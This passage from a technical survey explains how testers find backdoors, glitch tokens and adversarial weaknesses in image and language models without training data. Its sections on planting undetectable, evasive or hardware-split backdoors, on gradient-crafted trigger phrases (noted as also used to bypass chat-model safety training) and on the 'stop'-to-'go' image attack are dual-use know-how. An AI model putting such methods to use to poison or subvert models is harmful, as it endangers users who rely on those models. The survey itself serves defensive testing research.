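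FreeEagle avoids reconstructing the trigger. It assumes that the early layers turn the picture into features, including any trigger features, and that the later layers give the trigger priority over the features of the true class. It therefore tests only the later layers:

1. Split the network at a middle layer, such as the eighth in VGG-16.
2. For each class, start from random values at that layer and adjust them by gradient descent until the later layers strongly favour the class. Do this twice and average the results.
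3. Run each set of values through the later layers and record the probabilities of all the other classes.
4. For each class, average the probabilities it receives from the other classes' values.
5. Compute (largest average − Q₃) / (Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the averages.

If the averages for five classes, in thousandths, are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12, then Q₁ = 2, Q₃ = 3 and the score is 9. If the last average were 4, the score would be 1, about normal for clean networks that classify colour pictures. FreeEagle also flags unusually low scores. In a clean network, "cat" may stand out because cats resemble dogs. A weak backdoor can raise a second class to a similar level, which widens the gap between Q₁ and Q₃ and lowers the score.

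Fu and colleagues trained thousands of networks on four sets of pictures. The table gives the range of detection rates across the four sets, with false-alarm rates between 1% and 5%.

| Trigger | Works on any class (%) | Works on certain classes only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 97–99 | 71–89 |
| Faint pattern over the whole picture | 73–99 | 70–76 |
| Photo filter | 79–100 | 72–84 |

Even with clean pictures, Neural Cleanse found at most 33% of the class-specific backdoors in any of these tests. FreeEagle found 62% of backdoors with a natural trigger, such as a meadow behind a sheep. A tester who knows nothing about the attack would have to use one threshold for every kind of network and trigger. With such a threshold, FreeEagle's detection rate was 65% and its false-alarm rate was 4%.

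FreeEagle needs a network's weights but no images to inspect it. However, Fu and colleagues set its detection threshold using 30% of the networks they had trained. An outside tester would need clean reference networks for a similar task to set the threshold.

The method works less well on networks trained without data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) and on networks with few classes, because an outlier is harder to recognise among few values. An attacker can also try to confine the backdoor to the early layers. On traffic signs, this cut detection from 99% to 44%, but the trigger then worked only about 5% of the time.

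### TRODO and unrelated pictures

Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, look for a backdoor's effect on pictures that belong to none of the network's classes. A ten-class network should ideally give such a picture a probability near 0.1 for every class. They argue that planting a backdoor distorts the boundaries between classes and leaves "blind spots", where the network becomes confident about pictures it should not recognise. Their detector, TRODO, searches for these spots:

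1. Collect pictures unlike the training data and distort them heavily.
2. Record the highest class probability for each.
3. Use projected gradient descent to raise that probability within a Euclidean budget.
4. Average the increases, and report a backdoor if the average is too large.

The tester uses a clean surrogate network to set the budget and the threshold. If the same budget raises the average top probability from 0.1 to 0.5 on the surrogate but from 0.1 to 0.85 on the suspect network, the suspect network may have a backdoor.

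The ordinary version of TRODO uses distorted copies of a few clean examples from the same source as the training data. TRODO-Zero, the version for testers without clean examples, uses Tiny ImageNet, a public set of small photographs. It depends on this proxy data and a clean surrogate model, so it is not data-free.

Mirzaei and colleagues compared detectors on five datasets, using 160 clean networks and 160 with backdoors for each dataset. The backdoors were planted by eight attacks. In an "all-to-all" backdoor, the trigger changes the network's output from each class to a different wrong one, for example from each digit to the next. The table gives the average share of networks that each detector classified correctly.

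| Detector | One target class (%) | One target class, adversarially trained (%) | All-to-all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeEagle | 76.3 | 72.3 | 58.9 |
| MM-BD | 79.3 | 62.1 | 48.7 |
| TRODO-Zero | 79.4 | 77.0 | 79.2 |
| TRODO, with clean examples | 90.7 | 87.3 | 87.5 |

MM-BD also needs no clean examples. It searches from random starting points for the largest margin by which each class's score can exceed the others. It did as well as TRODO-Zero on ordinary backdoors with one target, but TRODO-Zero did better on the harder cases.

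These accuracies combine misses and false alarms. A score of 79.4% could mean that the detector found every backdoor but wrongly flagged 41% of clean networks, or that it flagged no clean networks but missed 41% of backdoors. Some of the comparison figures are also hard to explain. Neural Cleanse scores 23.1% on all-to-all backdoors, although a detector that labeled every network clean would score 50%.

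TRODO did worse on TrojAI, a benchmark from a US government research programme in which nearly half of the networks have backdoors. Its accuracy ranged from 77% to 86% in five rounds of image classifiers but fell to 61.3% in a later round. The classifiers in that round have up to 130 classes, and their triggers may work only in a certain place, colour or texture.

TRODO's accuracy also depends on which unrelated pictures it uses. For digit classifiers, accuracy was 94.6% with greyscale pictures of clothing and 70.9% with photographs of animals and vehicles. When the attacker trained the network specifically to evade TRODO, accuracy on all-to-all backdoors fell from 87.5% to 75.9%.

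### Reconstructing the trigger with a diffusion model

An unrestricted search over pixels may produce an ordinary crafted perturbation, which would also exist in a clean network. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, instead search with a pretrained diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. This favours patterns with visible structure. For every ordered pair of classes, the method works as follows:

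1. Start from random noise.
2. At each denoising step, move the picture along the gradient of log[f(target | x) / f(source | x)], where f is the probability that the suspect network gives to a class. Add a little extra noise.
3. Repeat the whole process until the network gives the target class a probability of at least 0.9 for the finished pattern.
4. Add the pattern to pictures representing the source class, and measure the average lead of the target's probability over the source's.

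If the largest lead across all pairs exceeds a threshold, DISTIL reports a backdoor and outputs the pattern. On clean networks, the patterns looked like unstructured noise.

*DISTIL* needs no clean training samples, but its diffusion model was trained on real pictures. The method therefore has the same hidden dependence on data as the generated test pictures in an earlier section.

The supplement to *DISTIL* reports accuracies between 87.6% and 92.8% on four network designs from BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences. For all-to-all backdoors, accuracy ranged from 81.3% with TrojanNN, an attack that tunes the trigger to activate particular units, to 90.8% with simple patches. On TrojAI, the AUC was between 0.78 and 0.85 in all six rounds, including 0.80 in the round where TRODO did badly. AUC does not depend on choosing a good threshold, so it isn't directly comparable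 with TRODO's 61.3% accuracy.

Checking every pair takes time. A network with 130 classes has 16,770 ordered pairs, and DISTIL took an average of 14.4 hours per network in that round. A faster version took about 12 minutes.

### False alarms when backdoors are rare

These experiments use roughly equal numbers of clean and backdoored networks, whereas most models on a sharing site are probably clean. Suppose a site scans 10,000 models, of which 100 have backdoors, using a detector with FreeEagle's overall detection rate of 65% and false-positive rate of 4%. It would flag 65 backdoored models and 396 clean ones, so only about one in seven flagged models would have a backdoor.

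A reconstructed trigger helps the tester check whether a flagged network is actually vulnerable. A tester with a few ordinary pictures can add the trigger to them and see whether the network's answers change. A small sticker that turns most road signs into "speed limit" is a serious failure whether someone planted it or it arose by accident. FreeEagle and TRODO don't produce a trigger for this check, although FreeEagle identifies the suspected target class.

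### Inspecting the weights without running the network

Some detectors look for traces of tampering in a network's weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) trains a linear classifier on the weights of many networks, some of them backdoored. The tester needs no pictures but does need a large collection of reference networks similar to the suspect one.

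The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that such methods can mistake naturally unusual weights for a backdoor. Compressing a network can also change its weights in ways that look like a backdoor or hide one. Attackers also adapt their methods as detectors improve.

*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes backdoors planted in vision-language models by editing the weights directly. The researchers gave an AI agent read-only access to the weights, with no pictures, no clean copy of the model and no permission to run it. The agent identified every backdoored model and flagged none of the clean ones. The edits affected only small parts of each model, which probably made them easier to recognise, so the result may not apply to backdoors that training has spread through the whole network.

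### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and colleagues, proves two limits on detection. Both rest on standard cryptographic assumptions that no computer can solve certain problems in a reasonable time.

An attacker can hide a backdoor in any model from a tester who can only send queries. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid one. To trigger the backdoor, the tester would have to forge a signature, so no realistic number of queries will reveal it. A tester who reads the weights may still notice the added check.

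The second result holds even when the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain learning methods based on random features. These methods draw many features at random and then learn how to combine them. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one, so having the training data would not help the tester.

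Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under these assumptions. This rules out a general test that could certify any model as free of backdoors. The result doesn't show that a typical downloaded model contains an undetectable backdoor, or that ordinary poisoning produces one. The second proof also doesn't cover modern deep networks, which usually learn their features instead of using random ones.

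*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples can't give a backdoor cryptographic protection. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers, so a tester with equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. If the attacker's procedure yields a model that misses 5% of triggers and reacts to 1% of other inputs, the tester's reconstruction is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

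This is of limited help to someone without clean examples, who is unlikely to have inputs labelled as triggers either. Kaneko's proof also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule once such inputs are available, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

### Backdoors that are partly in the hardware

All the detectors above assume that the weights and architecture determine what the network does, which is true only if the chip carries out the calculations faithfully. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes a backdoor split between the model and the chip that runs it, with only slight changes to the model. The paper reports that this backdoor evades leading defences without any special adjustment.

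If a tester copies the weights from such a product and runs them on a trustworthy computer, the hardware part of the backdoor is missing and the network may look clean. Tests on the finished device include the chip, but the tester usually has to rely on queries and still has to come across the trigger. A buyer worried about this kind of attack would need to have both the chip and the model inspected.

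## Testing language models whose training data is undisclosed

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. Developers rarely say exactly which text they trained it on, so outsiders usually have to test these models without the training data. Many ideas from the earlier sections still apply, but text differs from pictures in two ways.

First, text can't be changed gradually. A tester can brighten a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51, but can't move in tiny steps from "stop" to "go". The model splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a list of learned numbers, its embedding, and calculates with those. The gradient shows how to adjust an embedding to increase the loss, but the adjusted embedding usually doesn't match any token, so the tester can't enter it as text.

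Second, a language model's task can have many right answers. A tester can compare a road-sign classifier's label with the correct one, but a contract could have thousands of good summaries. Testers therefore tend to ask for something easy to mark, such as a letter from a multiple-choice list, an exact copy of a string, or the probability of a particular next word.

### Tokens that the training text left out

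Developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, often from a different and smaller collection of text. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. If a string is common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the training text, it becomes a token that rarely appears in training. Its embedding carries little meaning, and a prompt that contains the token can make the model produce nonsense. The best-known of these "glitch tokens" is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

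*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) showed how to find tokens that a model rarely or never saw in training, using its weights alone. In most models, the simplest indicator is a small input embedding. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, and only tokens that occur in the training text get updates that counteract it. If each step multiplied an unused embedding by 0.9999, then after 100,000 steps it would have shrunk to about 0.005% of its original size.

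This doesn't work for models that use the same embeddings to read tokens and to predict them. In those models, every training step changes every embedding, because the model also learns which tokens not to predict. Tokens that never occur all get pushed in a similar direction, so Land and Bartolo measure how close each token is to that direction. They take n tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders, and average their embeddings E:

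u = (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ) / n

distance(i) = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

Suppose two unused tokens have the embeddings (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3), so their mean is u = (0.2, 0.2). A token at (0.25, 0.15) has a cosine distance of 0.03 from u and looks suspicious, while one at (−0.6, 0.8) has a distance of 0.86 and looks normal.

A suspicious embedding doesn't prove that the token causes trouble, so the second half of the test runs the model:

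1. Set aside entries that prompts can't test properly, such as fragments of a character.
2. Rank the others by the indicator and keep the most suspicious 2%.
3. Put each candidate into three prompts that make a normal token almost certain to come next. One of them shows a device repeating the same token over and over.
4. Let the model generate three tokens after each prompt, and record the highest probability it ever gives to the candidate.
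5. Confirm the candidate as under-trained if that probability is below 1%.

The whole procedure is data-free. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
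| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained. Borrowed vocabularies seem to be a major cause. GPT-NeoX's developers built its vocabulary from its own training text, and the model has 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo's developers reused that vocabulary with different training text, and their model has 178. For Qwen1.5, 83% of the tested candidates failed, so many more under-trained tokens probably lie beyond the 2% cutoff.

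OLMo's developers publish its training data, which gave Land and Bartolo a rare chance to check their data-free test against the data itself. The indicators closely followed how often each token occurred in training, for common tokens as well as rare ones. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. Testing only the top 2% ranked by the indicators had confirmed 175 in that experiment, or 92% as many.

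The indicators depend on the training method. An earlier version of OLMo had no weight decay, so the size of its input embeddings was not a useful indicator. The 1% threshold is also strict, and some tokens that pass can still cause errors.

Land and Bartolo tested models with secret weights by relying on vocabularies shared with open models. They asked commercial models to reformat a list containing tokens that had failed in open ones, without changing its contents. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o got many of these strings wrong. Some candidate tokens from an older Claude vocabulary caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models.

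*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) describes another method, which searches for clusters of embeddings to find glitch tokens. It used 73% fewer queries than checking every token but found only 63% of the glitch tokens on average.

### Newer counts and a repair

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models instead of using the indicators. They asked each model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this definition, glitch tokens made up between 11.9% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.5% (Mistral-7B) of a model's vocabulary.

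These much higher figures don't mean that vocabularies have got worse, because counting letters is a different skill from recognising a token. On the repetition task alone, Llama-3.1-8B still failed on 11,733 tokens. In the earlier study, Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 for Llama3 8B, but they tested only 2,540 candidates, gave the model many examples to copy, and confirmed only tokens that it almost never produced. The number of failures also depends on the model, not just its vocabulary. Llama-3.1-70B has the same vocabulary as the 8B version but failed at least one task on 15,878 tokens, compared with 22,026 for the 8B version.

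Such failures can affect ordinary users. One model in the *GlitchPatch* paper described "fortawesome" as a fort-building game, but correctly described an icon library when the name was written with a space. Tang and colleagues repair such failures without changing the text or the model's weights. For each glitch token, they search for a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string, then feed the model that sequence instead. On average, 85.1% of the glitch tokens then passed all three tasks. In a more practical test on five models, with questions, copying and code that contained glitch tokens, the repair raised accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%.

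Tang and colleagues also cite user reports of similar problems in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. These reports are anecdotal, and nobody outside the companies that make these models can run the weight-based test on them.

### Searching for words with the gradient

A tester with the weights can also look for ordinary words that mislead a model. The gradient can't change a word gradually, but it can suggest which word to try next. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used it to find short phrases that cause a chosen wrong answer when placed in front of almost any input. These phrases are the text equivalent of universal perturbations. The search goes as follows:

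1. Start with a neutral phrase such as "the the the" in front of a batch of real inputs.
2. Compute the loss L for the wrong answer that the tester wants, and its gradient with respect to the embedding e of each word in the phrase, averaged over the batch. A lower loss now means a more successful phrase.
3. For each position, score every vocabulary entry e′ by the change in loss that the gradient predicts, (e′ − e) · ∇ₑL, and shortlist the lowest scores.
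4. Put the shortlisted words into the phrase, run the model to get the true loss, and keep the best combinations.
5. Repeat with further batches.

Suppose the current word has the embedding (0, 0) and the gradient is (−2, 1). A word at (0.5, −0.3) scores −1.0 − 0.3 = −1.3, and one at (−0.4, 0.2) scores 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. The first looks much better. But this prediction treats the loss as linear over the long distance between words, so the fourth step has to check it.

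Wallace and colleagues tested a network that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. They looked for phrases that would make it mislabel reviews when added to the text, excluding words that express an opinion, since adding "amazing" to a negative review would make the attack trivial. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive reviews cut accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. One added word lowered it to 46%, and ten lowered it to 13%. They searched for the phrases on one set of held-out reviews and measured their effect on another, so the method needs real examples but not the training data.

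Their other classifiers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For pairs in which the second sentence did follow, adding "nobody" to its start cut accuracy from about 90% to 0.5% or less in all three networks, although the search had used the gradients of only two. "Nobody" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so "contradicts" may sometimes be a reasonable answer. "Championship" is better evidence of a vulnerability, because it negates nothing and still cut accuracy to below 1%.

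Accuracy fell much less on pairs that contradicted each other, where the five most effective words lowered it by an average of 8 to 19 points. Wallace and colleagues link this to known biases in the training dataset. Searching the finished networks therefore exposed a flaw in the data.

These classifiers were small by today's standards, and the phrases were gibberish. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules can detect such phrases and describes an attempt to generate natural-sounding ones. Other researchers have used related search methods to get past the safety training of chat models.

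### Misspellings, paraphrases and formatting

Users are far more likely to make a typing error than to begin a question with a crafted phrase such as "zoning tapping fiennes". Testers can add such errors, or change a question's wording or layout without changing its meaning, and see whether the model's answers change, much as they test image models with corrupted pictures.

In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues published an influential early test, FormatSpread. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), it varied only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) reports that these changes shifted the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 percentage points. Rewording a prompt can also have a large effect. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a gap of 45.48 points between the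 best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored only 9.38% on the worst.

Testers can check a model's consistency without an answer key by reordering the options of a multiple-choice question. If the model picks "Paris" when it is option B, it should still pick "Paris" when it is option D. This requirement is an example of a metamorphic relation. A model that always answered B would score 25% on average over all the orders of four options, and the test would immediately reveal its bias toward that position.

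For more recent models, the most useful results come from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026). It altered the questions of six public multiple-choice tests in four ways: it made word-level changes such as typing errors, extra spaces and split words; put spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt; added context such as personas and emotional phrases; and used another language model, GPT-4o, to paraphrase the questions. In automated and human checks, 99.8% of the sampled questions kept all the information needed to answer them.

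The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the worst change of each type, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
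| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Newer models are steadier in some respects. Llama 3.3 lost less than Llama 3.1 of the same size to padding and added context, and padding hardly affected the two commercial models. But every model lost between 6 and 10 points to word-level changes, and GPT-5 lost about as much as the small Llama model. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and may do better with more. Both companies have since released newer models.

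Some of these losses are due to chance, because Romanou and colleagues ran each test once and reported the worst change of each type. Random variation would therefore produce some loss even if the wording had no effect. Marking may also cause some of the losses. If a program expects the letter B and the model writes out the option instead, the program may mark a correct answer wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examines whether prompt sensitivity is a fault of the models or a product of the way people evaluate them.

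Average accuracy can hide how often individual answers change, so Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model gets right:

variation from wording = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

variation from difficulty = variance of the pᵢ

Suppose a model is tested on several versions of four questions, and gets two right in every version, one in half the versions and one in none. The average variance across versions of the same question is 0.25/4 = 0.0625, and the variance between the questions' average scores is 0.172, so wording accounts for 27% of the total. In the experiments, wording accounted for about half the total in most open models and over a quarter in the commercial ones. Even a single type of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. A buyer therefore learns very little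 from a difference of a point or two between two models on one version of a test.

Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it more accurate but only slightly more robust. The average loss from three word-level changes fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Combining changes can lower accuracy far more. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 45%.

Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more robust. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites one study in which larger models were comparatively robust, and another in which even strong models did much worse on their least favourable prompts. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) compared seven kinds of prompt edit on 11 models and found that edits that moved more tokens out of their usual places were more likely to cause problems. The order of worked examples in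 a prompt can also change the results, though *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites evidence that order matters much less when a model gets hundreds of examples.

### Crafted images for vision-language models

If a model also accepts pictures, the tester can again alter the picture in small steps along the gradient. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates this on PaliGemma 2, an open model, with a photograph of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?" Given the unaltered photograph, the model correctly answers "stop".

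Projected gradient descent adjusts the picture's pixels and leaves the question unchanged. The loss it lowers is the model's logit for "stop" minus its logit for "go".

| Step | Logit for "stop" | Logit for "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 |

After four steps, "stop" was still nearly four times as likely as "go". By step 8 the answer had changed to "go", which after 20 steps was about 3,400 times as likely as "stop". The test needs the weights and one ordinary photograph. It covers one picture and one question, so it shows that the failure exists but not how common such failures are.

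PaliGemma 2 can produce any token in its vocabulary, whereas an ordinary traffic-light classifier might have only two possible answers. The same method made PaliGemma 2 answer "eject". A developer whose software handles only "stop" and "go" may not have planned for that, so the tester should check how the rest of the product handles an unexpected word.

NVIDIA also confined the changes to a white square to imitate a sticker. These patches would probably fail in the street without the averaging over positions and lighting described earlier. Position is easier to control on a computer screen, so an AI agent that reads screenshots might see a crafted banner advertisement exactly as its maker designed it.

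### Public questions that the model may have memorised

Language models are at particular risk of having been trained on the questions used to test them, because the questions and answers of public tests are often on the web. This overlap inflates accuracy scores.

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 200 questions on a 1,000-question test and can work out 60% of the rest. It will get those 200 right and about 480 of the other 800, for a score of 68%. A tester who sees only the score can't tell this model from one that can work out 68% of the answers without having memorised any.

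One way to find out is to paraphrase the questions. If the model has memorised the exact wording, this should remove part of its advantage, and the score should fall towards 60%. *Brittlebench* tested models on paraphrased questions, though it wasn't designed to detect memorisation. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 and the open models lost between 0 and 1.2, so their scores hardly depend on the exact wording.

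Neither result shows whether the models had memorised the questions. GPT-5 also lost several points to added context and typing errors, so it may be sensitive to any change. The other models' small losses don't rule out memorisation, because a paraphrase has the same answer as the original, and a model that has memorised the content of a question may recognise it in other words. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may be easier for other language models to understand, which could offset a real loss.

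A tester can deal with the first problem by also paraphrasing questions written after the model's release, which it can't have memorised. If paraphrasing lowers the model's score by 6 points on both the old and new questions, the cause is probably the paraphrasing itself. If the score drops by 6 points on the old questions but stays the same on the new ones, memorisation is the likelier explanation. To deal with the second problem, the tester has to rewrite the question so that its answer changes. In a sum about 12 apples at 30 pence each, the tester can change the 12 to 17, and a model that recites the old answer will be wrong.

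A model's weights can offer some evidence about its training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found groups of ethically concerning words in the output weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, in a pattern that suggests they were frequent in its training text. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* uses the weights of an open OpenAI model to argue that the company trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. One reader objected that many factors affect the size of an embedding, and that the argument assumes a particular use of weight decay. Even if correct, both findings concern only single vocabulary entries. A test question is dozens of tokens long, and the embeddings of those tokens don't reveal whether the training data contained them in that order.

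## How this compares with conventional software testing

A delivery firm charges £5 for parcels under 20 kg and £9 for parcels of 20 kg or more. Its programmer types "weight > 20" instead of "weight ≥ 20". A tester tries a parcel of exactly 20 kg, expects £9 and gets £5. The programmer finds and corrects the comparison, then keeps the 20 kg parcel as a regression test, a saved test that runs again after every later change. Each part of this routine has a counterpart in neural network testing, though some counterparts are weak.

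| Part of the test | Ordinary program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Written rules | Rarely more than examples and a competent person's judgement |
| Input | Chosen from the rules, or generated at random | Ordinary, crafted, corrupted or generated inputs |
| Expected output | Follows from the rules | A person's label, or a substitute for one |
| Fault | A line or condition that a programmer can point to | Usually spread over many weights |
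| Repair | Edit the line | Retrain, edit weights or add a patch |
| Regression test | Rerun the saved tests | Rerun the saved tests and repeat the search |

Most of the differences arise because neural networks lack a specification. People train networks for tasks whose rules they can't write down. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) points out that writing a full specification for a self-driving car would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver.

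The two kinds of testing differ least in their inputs. A tester of the parcel program would try weights just below, at and just above 20 kg, because mistakes tend to occur at boundaries. Ahuja and colleagues mention that boundary testing also works on networks. The parcel tester can look up the boundary in the price list, but nobody has written down where a network switches from "stop" to "yield". Projected gradient descent and the label-only searches are ways to find that boundary.

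### The expected output

Software testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of knowing the right output. A person can label a hundred road signs in an afternoon, but not the tens of thousands of pictures that an automatic search produces. Even experts are slow to label some inputs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program file that may be malicious, which a security professional often can't determine without running it. Testers therefore use three substitutes for a label.

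The crafted and corrupted inputs in the earlier sections mostly rely on label preservation, meaning that the seed's label is also correct for every altered copy. A tester without labels can compare the network's predictions on the seed and the copy.

A metamorphic relation is more general, because it can also describe how the output should change. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check a calculator by testing whether sin(0.7) equals sin(π − 0.7). Tsong Chen, Shing Cheung and Shiu Ming Yiu proposed this way of testing programs in 1998. Ahuja and colleagues give relations for a network that draws boxes around objects. Mirroring the picture should move the boxes to the mirrored positions, and pasting in another object without covering the others should increase the number of boxes.

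Differential testing compares the outputs of several programs that do the same job. William McKeeman described it for ordinary software in 1998, and other researchers have since used it on C compilers, PDF viewers and the software that checks website certificates. If two compilers turn the same source code into programs that give different results, and the language's rules allow only one result, at least one compiler has a bug.

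### DeepTest and the steering angle

Tian and colleagues applied metamorphic testing to three networks that steer a car from camera pictures. The networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition run by the online school Udacity. The researchers' tool shifted, scaled, sheared, rotated and blurred the pictures, changed their brightness and contrast, and added artificial rain and fog.

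The simplest relation would require the same steering angle before and after the change. That is too strict, since a car can follow a road safely at slightly different angles. Tian and colleagues allowed a tolerance based on the network's usual error:

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human label for seed picture i, θₜᵢ is the angle the network predicts for the altered picture, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered pictures. The tester chooses λ. A smaller λ raises more false alarms, and a larger one misses more faults.

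The competition scaled steering angles so that −1 and 1 stand for the sharpest turns, 25 degrees to either side. Chauffeur's MSE was 0.06, so λ = 5 allows a squared error of 0.30. That is an error of √0.30 ≈ 0.55, or nearly 14 degrees. If the human label is 0.10, an output of 0.75 in fog breaks the relation because its squared error is 0.65², or about 0.42. The model would pass with an output of 0.50, although the car would be steering 10 degrees away from the human driver's angle.

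The relation also needs a safeguard against changes that alter the right answer. Rotating a picture by 30 degrees, for example, may make the correct steering angle quite different. For the simple changes, Tian and colleagues therefore counted only settings under which the network's mean squared error stayed within ε of its value on unaltered pictures. They didn't apply this filter to rain and fog, which shouldn't affect the steering angle, or to combinations of changes built by a guided search.

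The next table gives the number of violations across all three networks, with ε = 0.03 for the simple changes. The second column gives the error that the relation would allow for Chauffeur.

| λ | Allowed error (degrees) | Simple changes | Rain | Fog | Guided combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 |
| 5 | 14 | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 |
| 10 | 19 | 3 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 |

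Tian and colleagues chose λ = 5 for their main result of 6,339 erroneous behaviours. They checked the reported images and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. That is a good rate, but a tolerance of 14 degrees probably helped a great deal. They checked only the reported violations, so the result doesn't show how many dangerous angles the test missed.

The filter can also hide real faults. It can't distinguish a change that alters the right answer from one that makes the network fail on most pictures, since both raise the average error. If a network steered badly after almost every small shift, the filter could remove those failures from the list of faults.

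Their relation requires a human label for each seed, which it compares with the network's output. A tester with unlabelled road pictures could replace θ̂ᵢ with the network's own angle for the seed, but would then have to choose the tolerance by judgement, for instance five degrees. This version would miss any case where the network steers wrongly both before and after the change.

### DeepXplore and disagreement between networks

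Pei and colleagues needed no labels. They took several networks built for the same task and searched for inputs on which the networks disagree:

1. Choose an unlabelled seed that all the networks put in the same class, c.
2. Pick one network, j, at random.
3. Change the input by gradient steps so that network j becomes less confident in c while the others stay confident.
4. At the same time, push up the output of some internal unit that no test has yet activated, so that the tests exercise more of the network.
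5. Stop when network j gives a different answer from the others.

A single objective combines the third and fourth steps:

maximise Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of the chosen internal unit. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each aim. Suppose three networks are shown a picture of a car and give "car" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the unit's output is 0, and the search picks the third network as the one whose probability it will try to lower. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the objective is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.9 + 0 = 0.80. After some steps the probabilities are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.30 and the unit's output is 0.5, which raises the objective to 0.85 + 0.75 − 0.30 + 0.05 = 1.35. If the third network now gives "face" the highest probability, the search adds the picture to the test set.

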